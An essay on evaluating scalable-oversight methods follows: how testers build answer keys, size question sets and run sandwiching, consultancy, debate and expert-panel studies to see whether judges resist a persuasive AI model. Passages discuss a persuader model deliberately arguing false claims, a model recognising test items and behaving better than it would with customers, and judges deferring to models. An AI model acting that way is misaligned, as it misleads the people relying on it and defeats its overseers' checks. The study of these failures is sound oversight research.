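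Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers in the field had disagreed about the conjecture and that most would not have bet on either side, so without help they would have judged it little better than by guessing. The disproof is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*), and very few people could assess it. Huiberts had not looked at the proof when writing, but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

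A Lean certificate is a sensible reason to believe a theorem, so a tester has to hide it from the judges. Judges who know that Lean has confirmed one side can skip the argument. The persuader should argue in ordinary mathematical prose, and the tester should use the certificate only as the answer key.

The famous results become unusable once they are public, since judges can look them up and later models will train on them. A developer could instead use results that it has proved but not released, or lemmas (intermediate statements) from long proofs that hardly anyone has read. The tester can create a false claim by altering a lemma, for instance by tightening a bound, but then needs a Lean proof that the altered version is false, not just a failed search for a proof that it is true.

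Many candidate questions are available. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 AI-written papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and neighboring fields as of October 7, and marks which groups of results have a Lean version. It also repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues", so a tester should take questions only from the groups with a Lean version.

Even then, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the question in English (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers from OpenAI on spaces that share the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it in their smooth structure. The papers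 argue that infinitely many such spaces exist, but the central theorem that Lean accepted shows that one exists, so a tester could ask judges whether there is one.

Adding proofs makes a test harder but doesn't extend it to other kinds of argument. Lean rejects a proof that leaves out something necessary, but no such checker exists for a policy argument that leaves out evidence from two cities. Historical claims rest on incomplete records that scholars weigh differently, and people dispute whether many ethical questions could have an answer key at all. Judges also rarely care whether a theorem about polytopes is true, whereas the schoolteacher may drive to work and so have a stake in the policy. Judges' performance on lemmas shows how they handle long chains of reasoning, but testers still need forecasts and withheld studies to learn how they handle selective evidence.

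### Faults that spoil a question set

Errors in the answer key can make good judges look worse than they are. Suppose judges accept 95% of true claims and no false ones, and the key is wrong on 2% of two-option questions. Then 2% of the claims labeled false are true, and the judges will appear to accept 1.9% of false claims. A tester could not use this key to show that the rate is below 1%.

Errors on that scale are common in difficult question sets. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many fields. They confirmed 668 without changes, repaired 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Outside experts reviewed each question, the team compared the answer key with repeated attempts by several models, and the team's own experts made the final decision.

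A cheaper check is to have a model audit the answer key. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions, most of which leading models had missed or disagreed about. It saw the key but not the other models' answers, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, reviewed the 136 questions that the auditor had flagged and agreed that 125 had a problem.

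Statistical methods can find suspect questions without anyone reading them, by looking for unusual patterns in which models answer them correctly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flagged questions this way, and manual inspection confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 questions on GPQA Diamond. On these, stronger models tended to agree on an option marked wrong. That could mean the answer key is wrong or the option is a very tempting wrong answer, and only a specialist can tell which. The tester should finish any audit before judges see the questions, because afterwards it is too easy to blame the key whenever the judges do badly.

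Answers that a model saw in training cause different problems for judges and persuaders. A model judge that has memorized the answers no longer needs the persuader. Khan and colleagues' judges scored 48% on two-option questions when they couldn't see the story, so they showed no sign of having memorized the answers. The persuader is supposed to know the answer, but if it recognizes the question, it may behave better than it would with a customer. To check for this, a tester can give it the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. The tester can also rewrite exam questions as ordinary requests, mix them with real ones that have no answer key, and ask another copy of the model to pick out the test items. If the copy does better than chance, the test items are still recognizable.

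Human judges may already know some answers too, and a baseline of unaided answers can correct for this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the arguments. It also arranged for about half of the judges to start with the right general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one. Comparing each judge's two answers shows how many people a persuader moved in each direction, which a single score at the end cannot show. Asking first may make people reluctant to change their answer, so it would be worth having a few judges skip the first question.

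The persuader may itself be mistaken about a question. When it chose which answer to defend in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, judges were equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. To separate mistakes from lies, the tester can first ask the persuader each question several times, with no side assigned and no judge to convince. If it reliably gives the right answer, its later argument for the wrong one is a deliberate falsehood. If it reliably gives a wrong answer, the tester should recheck the answer key. The medical audit included 94 questions on which none of twelve models had matched the key and at least eight had chosen the same other option. Both reviewers found fault with the key in 59 of them. If the key is correct, the tester should keep the question and report it separately, because a large part of the council's worry is that the model will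 be sincerely wrong about the buses.

### How many questions a test needs

Judges who accept no false claims in a test might still accept some later. If they accept a share *p* of false claims, the chance that they accept none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that a perfect record leaves plausible. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, or 1.0% for 300 trials.

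| Independent false claims | Accepted | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 128 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 198 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

The 128 in the table is the number of questions per task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and 198 is the total number of questions in GPQA Diamond. With one false claim per question, even a perfect result on Diamond could not establish that judges accept fewer than 1% of false claims. After a single mistake, a tester would need 473 trials to bring the bound back down to 1%. Looser standards require far fewer trials. The council in the earlier example could tolerate judges who accept about 16% of false claims, and a test with 100 false claims would support the conclusion that the judges meet that standard if they accepted no more than 9.

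These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and verdicts from many judges on the same question are not. Suppose a persuader can convince every judge of 5% of false claims and no judge of the rest. A test with 300 different questions and one judge for each would almost certainly expose it. A test with 10 questions and 30 judges for each also produces 300 verdicts, but there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 involves a claim from that 5%. The tester would then record no false acceptances and report a bound of 1%, when the right bound for 10 questions is 26%.

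Judges of the same question usually agree in part, so their verdicts are not independent. If *m* judges assess each question and their verdicts have a correlation of *r*, then *N* verdicts are worth roughly *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, with five judges per question and a correlation of 0.2, 300 verdicts are worth about 167. The same problem arises when one judge answers many questions, because a gullible judge will be misled repeatedly. Carro and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant only one debate, but their 507 human judgments cover only ten topics, so they are much better evidence about those topics than about others. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on new questions and assign several judges to only a few, to estimate the correlation.

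## Running a sandwiching study with non-experts, a model and experts

A tester who has questions with known answers still has to recruit judges, decide what they may do with the model, and choose what to compare their scores with. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) introduced the design known as sandwiching. Cotra suspected that GPT-3 had absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but its answers tended to imitate those strangers. Cotra asked how people who understood less about illness than the model could get its best advice and know that they had.

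Her suggestion was to place the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and then look for a way to help the first group reproduce the judgments of the second. People who cannot program might try to supervise a coding model as well as software engineers would, for example, or people who speak only English might supervise translations from French with nothing but a dictionary. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure:

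1. The tester chooses a task on which the model is more capable than the non-experts, but on which experts can still tell good work from bad.
2. The non-experts work with the model in any way they like, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written.
3. They stop when they are confident that the results are reliable.
4. Only then do the experts check the results, comparing them with what the model produces under their own supervision.
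5. If the non-experts fell short, the tester changes the method and repeats the study.

A study close to the bus question could use the lawyer, the engineer and the schoolteacher as the non-experts, and transport economists who have evaluated earlier free-bus schemes as the experts. The three readers would question the model about a city whose traffic results are not yet public, and the economists would then mark the readers' verdicts.

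Researchers can easily break the second step by accident. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra agreed with a reader that experts and their data must stay out of the process entirely. If an economist writes the instructions and advises participants to ask which cities the model left out, the participants are using expertise that the council would not have. General advice, such as asking the same question twice in different words, is acceptable because it would apply to any subject.

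If the non-experts' verdicts match the experts', and the non-experts can tell which of their verdicts to rely on, they have managed without experts on that task. This is some evidence that the same method would work where there are no experts to ask. Bowman and colleagues want methods that people can apply correctly on the first attempt, with nobody to correct them, because people who supervise models that surpass every expert will have to work that way, as the council already has to.

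### The first test

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists mostly of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, which was given the full story for QuALITY questions, and then a different 100 without the assistant.

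| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best method for the model alone, the model wrote 20 chains of reasoning, a second model picked the best one, and the first model answered from it. The combined vote weighted each participant's answer by confidence. People who simply chatted with the model beat both the model alone and their own unaided scores by about 10 points or more on each task.

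The participants also wrote useful notes on their methods. They asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence its later responses. They asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

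The study left out some of the hardest parts of the design. It used answer keys instead of experts to mark answers, and its expert score for the exam questions is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Jones and colleagues found that such feedback makes a large difference, but in this study accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the participants' work.

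Bowman and colleagues also dropped one participant from each task for doing too well alone. These two scored 84% and 89% unaided, above the model's best score, so they did not qualify as the non-experts the design requires. Removing them was reasonable, but doing so makes cases where the model fails to help harder to see. A tester should set the cutoff in advance and apply it to scores from a separate round of unaided questions.

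The results for confidence are less encouraging than those for accuracy. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. Participants accepted some false claims because the model's wording was confident and they knew too little to object. The council would have no answer key for identifying which of its near-certain judgments were wrong.

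### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) went back to the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Those who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be right. The pattern was stronger in unpublished data from a repeat of the experiment with a better model, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. These results do not fit well with Bowman and colleagues' view that cross-examining the model had helped participants.

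Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. As a rough check, suppose a participant knows 43 of 100 answers and guesses among the four options on the other 57. She scores about 57, as the real participants did on their own. If she instead accepts the model's answers on those 57 questions without evaluating its arguments, and 57% of those answers are right, she scores about 76, close to the 75.4% that the real participants scored with the model.

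The calculation assumes that she can tell which answers she knows and that the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. The transcripts don't prove that anyone behaved this way. People presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if talking helped. But the data provide little evidence that cross-examination caused the gain on the exam questions.

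On the timed stories, the number of messages had no clear relationship to accuracy. This explanation doesn't work there because participants could not have known the answers without reading the story, though they could check a quotation against the text. This half of the original result holds up better, but it shows people overcoming an information gap, since the story contained the evidence and they lacked only the time to find it.

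As models improve, people who answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest will increasingly just defer. The lawyer, the engineer and the schoolteacher know a few things about their city that the model may not, but they don't already know the answers to questions about free-bus schemes. If they could contribute only what they already knew, they would help very little here.

### Two studies with a model that is right three times in four

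Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies designed to make this strategy useless. They chose contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar, because few participants would know the answers. Every question had two options. They fixed the model's accuracy at 75%, and participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one from each subject. GPT-3.5 had earlier answered three of the four correctly. Participants gave a probability for each option, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. Half of them first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each option.

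Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. Final accuracy was 73% among participants who saw the two arguments and 69% among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the model well, but this had no detectable effect.

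The two arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. People who had read both were more accurate on those questions than people who had not, and they were not detectably less accurate when the model was right. But they became less confident in the model's answers generally, including its right ones, so their probabilities were further from the truth on average. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison of accuracy on the model's wrong answers, so it needs repeating.

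Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer this time. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. Only 40 participants reached the answer by drawing contradictions out of the model, piecing together several replies, or both. A tester should therefore record what the model argues in each conversation, or use a fixed argument, since otherwise judges get credit for catching errors that the model did not repeat. Looking for contradictions would also work less well against a more consistent persuader.

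Participants in the second study had better conditions. They were 106 freelancers whom the researchers had screened with a short version of the task, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave one probability at the start, a second after reading GPT-4's answer and its argument for it, and a third after researching online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

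The research questions did not help. Participants who had them got 73% right, and those without them got 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse. In a second wave, which paid $15 for each correct answer, the two groups were about equal. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of this work, reports that specialists reviewed the research questions for the 12 items GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions would point a non-expert toward the right answer.

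Ten more people worked with a search engine and no AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, from 50% to 90%, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI kept anyone from scoring higher. Still, the scores of the 106 clustered just below 75%, as they would if people mostly deferred to a model that was right 75% of the time.

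The most worrying result is that participants, on average, became surer of GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the wave with bonuses. One participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct.

A search that finds no contradiction does justify a little more confidence. Suppose 20 minutes of searching reveals a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and seems to reveal one for 5% of right answers. If the model is right 75% of the time, finding none should raise a person's confidence in the answer to about 80%. Someone who becomes nearly certain has overestimated how well the search detects wrong answers.

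Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. This is plausible, and some participants described using their research to see whether it agreed with the AI. But the study had no group that researched first, saw the AI's answer afterwards, and answered the same confidence questions at each stage. It therefore cannot separate this bias from the difficulty of finding good evidence about surgery in 20 minutes. Adding such a group would be cheap. If that group does better, the council could ask its readers to look into free buses before giving them the model's report.

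### What total accuracy hides

Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 two-option questions. One judge always defers to it and scores 75. Another catches 10 of its 25 errors but also rejects 10 of its 75 correct answers, so also scores 75. A third rejects 20 answers at random. On average, 5 of those are wrong and 15 are right, so this judge scores 65.

| Judge | Score | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Acceptance gap | Score if the model were right half the time |
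|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 75 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50 |
| Catches 10 errors, rejects 10 right answers | 75 | 87% | 60% | 27 points | 63 |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 65 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 50 |

The first judge is like Smith, the inspector who approved every widget, but has the same score as the second. Testers should therefore always split the results by whether the model was right. The figures in the last column hold only if each judge's rates of accepting true and false claims stay the same, which is an optimistic assumption if the model gets worse by learning to deceive.

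Splitting the results also gives a fairer picture of the first study by Recchia and colleagues. Their figures imply that participants ended up with the right answer on about 82% of the questions the model had originally got right and 38% of those it had got wrong. They therefore went along with about 62% of its wrong answers, roughly 20 points less than for its right ones. They would have scored higher overall by copying the model, but they had some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Part of the gap came from what they already knew and from the conversations in which the model argued for the right answer after all.

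Total accuracy is still useful if the tester compares it with plain deference, the score that judges would get by accepting everything, which is easy to calculate. A judge can beat that score only by being right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the model, and this gets harder as the model improves. If the model is right on 95 of 100 questions, a judge who overrules it 10 times and catches 4 of its 5 errors scores 93, two points below plain deference.

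Testers should also compare any method for helping judges with open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer, because this is close to how people already use chatbots. Both studies by Recchia and colleagues used it as the control condition, and neither of their aids produced a clear overall gain over it. In 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. They had tested only two simple aids on two-option questions, so their results are weak evidence about stronger aids. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that adding an opponent made model judges less likely to accept a wrong answer the AI had chosen, which resembles the effect of showing people both arguments.

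### Training the consultant to convince

Open consultancy is easy to beat as a baseline if the consultant is a well-behaved chatbot that makes a modest effort to explain its answers. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that developers should train the consultant to be as convincing as possible. In his scheme, the model chooses an answer and argues for it, a judge rates how likely the answer is to be right, and the rating becomes the model's reward. After training, people take whatever answer the model chooses.

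Roger argues that if the truth is easier to argue for, training an untrusted model to persuade and letting it pick its side will push it toward the truth, even if it would otherwise deceive. Suppose the best honest case about the buses would convince 60% of readers and the best dishonest case 55%. Any single reader is a poor judge, but a model that has learned these averages would choose the honest case every time because it gets more reward that way. If the percentages were reversed, it would choose the dishonest case every time, whereas a consultant with a randomly assigned side would argue for the truth half the time.

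A tester can estimate which side the training would favor by calculating the agent score difference for each known-answer question. The scheme also depends on judges continuing to scrutinize the arguments. If they notice that the consultant is usually right and start believing it automatically, every answer earns the full reward and the training no longer favors the truth. Roger therefore wants judges to rate each argument as if the consultant's side had been assigned at random.

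Some researchers who had assigned sides at random replied to Roger that they wanted to rule out high scores from plain deference, and that starting from even odds makes a supervision method's effect easier to measure. Random assignment seems right for finding out how much judges learn from an argument, and Roger's baseline seems right for deciding whether to adopt a method instead of simply asking the model. Another reply questioned whether the truth is easier to argue for when a judge hears only one side, since a non-expert might find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational just as convincing as a proof that it is irrational. Roger accepts that the scheme fails if a model can argue equally well for the true and false answers.

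Recchia and colleagues did not train their consultants this way, so their control conditions were easier to beat than Roger's version would be. Ordinary chatbots do get some training in being convincing, though. Roger points out that rewarding a model for replies that raters like is nearly the same as rewarding it for convincing them, except that raters also care about other things and may already know some of the answers. A tester can bring the baseline closer to Roger's version by having the model write several arguments for each of its possible answers and submit the one that a model of the judge rates most convincing.

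### When there is no single right answer

Cotra was most interested in tasks with no simple test of success, such as giving advice or writing. Two-option exam questions are very different from these tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted sandwiching to writing the requirements for a new website, a task with many acceptable results. The non-expert knows roughly what the site is for but cannot specify it as a professional would, and the model has to produce a full requirements document.

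To create a standard for comparison, the researchers collected the features of 37 real websites and had a language model turn each set into a document, which served as the user's hidden intention. The user began with a vague request, such as a site for sharing recipes. In the new method, the model broke the project into small decisions and asked the user to choose or rank options for each. The user could also answer that they didn't care or didn't know. The model used earlier answers to decide what to ask next. A second model then split the hidden document into individual requirements and counted how many the new document met.

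| Share of requirements met | Coding tool, no conversation | Ordinary conversation | Step-by-step choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%. This figure compares the new method with ordinary conversation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where ordinary conversation did worse than no conversation. The improvement over the coding tool is 19%. The gain is large with GPT-5 by either comparison but small with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

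A tester can use the scoring method for open-ended work, in which experts list in advance what a good report must contain and mark each item separately, rather than marking the whole report right or wrong. For a report on free buses, the list might include all five comparable cities, the effect on people who now walk, and the cost of extra vehicles. A report that omitted two of the cities would lose marks even if every sentence were true.

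This study is a very limited test of people, though. A language model that could see the hidden document played the user in all 37 cases. Its choices matched those of human annotators 68% of the time, which is fairly good given that the annotators matched each other 72% of the time. But someone who can consult a complete statement of what they want is hard to talk out of it. Real users often work out what they want during the conversation, and then the model they are talking to can influence the standard they use to judge its work.

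Only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases, and the documents got closer to the hidden intention as the conversations went on. In a published example, the model offered several options for a website-monitoring service and marked some as recommended. The user accepted the recommendation on two of the three questions. That may have been sensible, but a user who was simply deferring to the model would have done the same. A tester could check for deference by marking an option that conflicts with the user's stated needs as recommended and measuring how often users accept it.

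A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that sandwiching could solve this kind of problem. The commenter's example was a business owner who doesn't know the law and hires a lawyer who doesn't know the business to draft a contract. The commenter expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a much better contract than the pair, even though people have been working on this problem for centuries. If so, it is fair to judge a method by how much of the gap between the pair and the expert owner it closes, which requires having some real experts do the same task.

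### When no experts are left above the model

All of these studies need someone who can judge whether the model was right. Cotra's design relies on experts who know more about the task than the model does, but a growing number of fields may have no such experts. One warning sign is that leading models now answer nearly all of the hardest GPQA science questions correctly.

Using experts who are weaker than the model as the reference biases the judges' scores as well as adding noise. Suppose a model is right on 95% of two-option questions and the experts are right on 80%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the model will be right on 19 of those. On those 19, a tester who treats the experts' answers as the key will mark judges down for accepting true claims and give them credit for rejecting them. Judges who share the experts' mistakes will therefore appear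 to be the best at telling true claims from false ones.

A tester can put the model back between the non-experts and the experts by using an older model, or by handicapping people who could do the task, as Bowman and colleagues did with the five-minute limit. Both are useful for comparing methods cheaply, but an older model may be less persuasive than the one people will use. A person who is short of time could also still recognize a good answer on seeing the evidence, while someone facing a model that understands the subject better than anyone may not be able to.

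Experts may still be able to check work they could not have done themselves, especially if they have weeks to study a question that judges had only minutes to consider. For the bus plan, transport economists could find the two missing cities and test the model's assumptions about new passengers. They might still disagree about how many drivers would switch to the bus.

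## Using an expert panel where no answer key exists

The transport economists may be the best check the council has left, but their verdict on the buses is not an answer key. A tester could treat it as the truth, as the best estimate anyone can make today, or only as agreement among transport economists. The tester has to state which, because the same result means something different in each case.

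Suppose the panel concludes that free buses will cut traffic, and the persuader argues that they won't. If the tester treats the verdict as the truth, the persuader is wrong. If the verdict is a best estimate, the persuader is probably wrong, but its argument may include something the panel missed. If the verdict only records agreement within the profession, the persuader disagrees with what transport economists usually believe, and the tester has learned little about whether free buses cut traffic.

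Medical researchers face this problem when no single test can settle who has a disease. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that used a panel of experts instead. They consider this acceptable where nothing better exists, but warn that it is subjective and may be hard to reproduce. Experts' verdicts may also reflect what their profession agrees on. In the study defended in *Reply to Schouten et al*, the criteria for classifying chronic pain and the experts used to test them relied on the same concepts, which the reply concedes may have inflated their agreement. A persuader that learned about buses from transport economists' papers may agree with a panel of transport economists for the same reason.

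Treating the panel's labels as the truth also distorts the acceptance gap. Suppose judges accept 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones, a gap of 30 points, and half the claims are true. If the panel labels 80% of claims correctly and its errors are unrelated to the judges', the judges will appear to accept 74% of true claims and 56% of false ones. The measured gap is 18 points, which is the real gap multiplied by 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1). A tester who has measured the panel's accuracy on questions with known answers can reverse this calculation, provided the panel is equally accurate on the open questions.

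The distortion is reversed if the panel has read the persuader's argument. In the extreme case, the argument has the same effect on the panel as on the judges, so their verdicts always match and the measured gap is 100 points whatever the truth is. Medical researchers call a milder form of this *incorporation bias*. Experts who see the result of the test under study give it too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

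### Running the panel

Suppose the tester recruits twelve economists to estimate the probability that car traffic will fall by at least 5% in the plan's first year. The tester should choose economists who already disagree about free buses, and should choose them before seeing the persuader's argument. Otherwise the tester could, even unintentionally, fill the panel with people who already hold the persuader's view. It also helps to include different kinds of expertise, such as someone who builds traffic models and someone who has run a bus network. Most panels in the medical review had only two or three members, which Bertens and colleagues thought low for questions difficult enough to need a panel.

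All twelve economists first read the same file of evidence about the city and privately record a probability and their confidence in it. Without this record, the tester could credit the argument with beliefs the economists already held. The tester randomly picks six to read the persuader's argument, while the other six spend the same time reviewing the file. All twelve then answer again. The answers from the six who didn't read the argument show how much people change their minds just by thinking for longer, and they can't contain errors that came from the argument.

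Two unexposed panels would also disagree sometimes, so the tester needs to know how often. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, divided six specialists into two panels and had both assess the same 20 patients to measure how well the panels agreed. It also withheld from the panels the results of nearly all the tests it was evaluating. If two unexposed panels of economists reach different verdicts on a fifth of questions, the tester should expect about that much disagreement between exposed and unexposed panels even if the argument has no effect.

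Economists who don't see the argument may miss good evidence it contains. Bertens and colleagues suggest *staged unblinding*, in which the panel gives one verdict before seeing the result under study and another after. For the bus question, it would be useful to add a middle stage, in which a research assistant could extract the argument's checkable facts, confirm them, and give the economists the list without the argument. If they change their minds at this stage, the facts persuaded them. If they change only after reading the full text, the tester should look closely at how the model framed those facts. A list of facts can still be selective, so the economists should be free to look for what is missing.

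The tester should also hide who wrote the argument. Some economists would trust it more because the model has been right before, and others would dismiss it because a machine wrote it. Adding arguments by human experts in the same format makes the author harder to guess.

Experts should vote before they discuss a case, since discussion can produce agreement without improving the answers. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* reports a pilot in which three experts diagnosed eleven patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Discussion raised the average degree of consensus from 52% to 94%, but the experts' average confidence in the diagnoses did not rise from its initial 85%. A tester who recorded only the final diagnoses would think the cases were much clearer than they were.

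The tester should publish the individual votes, the confidence ratings and the reasons for dissent. If only the majority verdict is published, a 7–5 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. Only 29 of the 81 medical studies explained how they handled disagreements, and 67 left out some key information about the panel or its methods.

### When a larger panel does worse

The mathematical case for using several experts comes from the *jury theorem*, which Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to judges who choose between two options, make independent errors, and are each right more than half the time. A majority of them is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) points out that if the judges are right even slightly less than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches zero as the panel grows.

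With five judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%. The chances for four and five are 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. If a persuasive argument for the wrong answer lowers each judge to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

| Independent judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
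|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Bad advice can push experts' accuracy below 50%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%. If five very experienced radiologists voted independently on a two-option question with those accuracies, their majority would be right 96% of the time with correct suggestions and 42% with wrong ones.

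Experts may be misled even by advice they dislike. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered before and after seeing a model's output. When the output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, even though they tended to rate such output as neutral or poor. Seeing the model's reasoning did not help. A tester should therefore measure how the economists' verdicts change rather than rely on their opinion of the argument.

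The persuader will also argue for true claims. Suppose each economist accepts 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones after reading the argument, a gap of 20 points. A majority of a five-person panel accepts 94% and 68%, a gap of 26 points. But a majority of a 25-person panel accepts nearly all true claims and 85% of false ones, a gap of only 15 points. As the panel grows further, the majority approves almost every claim, true or false.

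The votes can still help separate true claims from false ones. If the tester requires 18 of the 25 economists to accept a claim instead of 13, the panel accepts 89% of true claims and 15% of false ones, a gap of 74 points. To set that threshold, the tester must first use questions with known answers to measure how often economists accept true and false claims. The percentages are also correct only if the economists err independently, which is unlikely if they have all read the same argument.

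### One argument, many readers

If the model leaves two cities out of its argument, every economist who doesn't already know about those cities is likely to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, each argument convinces either everyone or no one, and the panel of 25 economists is no more accurate than one economist alone. It accepts 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones whether the tester requires 13 votes or 18.

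The formula for correlated verdicts on known-answer questions also covers the cases in between. If the correlation between the economists' errors is 0.4, five votes are worth about 1.9 independent ones, 25 are worth about 2.4, and no panel of any size is worth more than 2.5. The tester can lower the correlation somewhat by having the persuader write a new argument for each economist, but a model that leaves two cities out of one argument will probably leave them out of the others.

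A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies courts and committees that someone has captured to get a particular verdict. One way to do this is to force the members to agree. Agreement is then a sign of capture, and the best defense is a rule against convicting when all the members agree. The tester should not reject every unanimous vote, because decisive true evidence would also make the economists agree. But if the unexposed economists split 3–3 and the exposed ones vote 6–0, the argument probably caused the unanimity.

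Capture can also mean packing a panel with enough members to control the outcome while the others dissent on the record. Dewan argues this needs a different defense. In a panel test, choosing the experts before anyone knows the persuader's claim helps against packing, but it doesn't stop a single argument from misleading all of them.

### Votes, discussion and outnumbered judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online to test several ways of combining judgments. The questions were about scientific and technological developments, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued one side in consultancy and both sides in debate.

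| Method | Sample | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After a debate, 21% of people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. After consultancy, 20% switched to the right answer and 22.5% switched to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. People in consultancy heard one side and became more confident without becoming more accurate, which is close to the council's situation.

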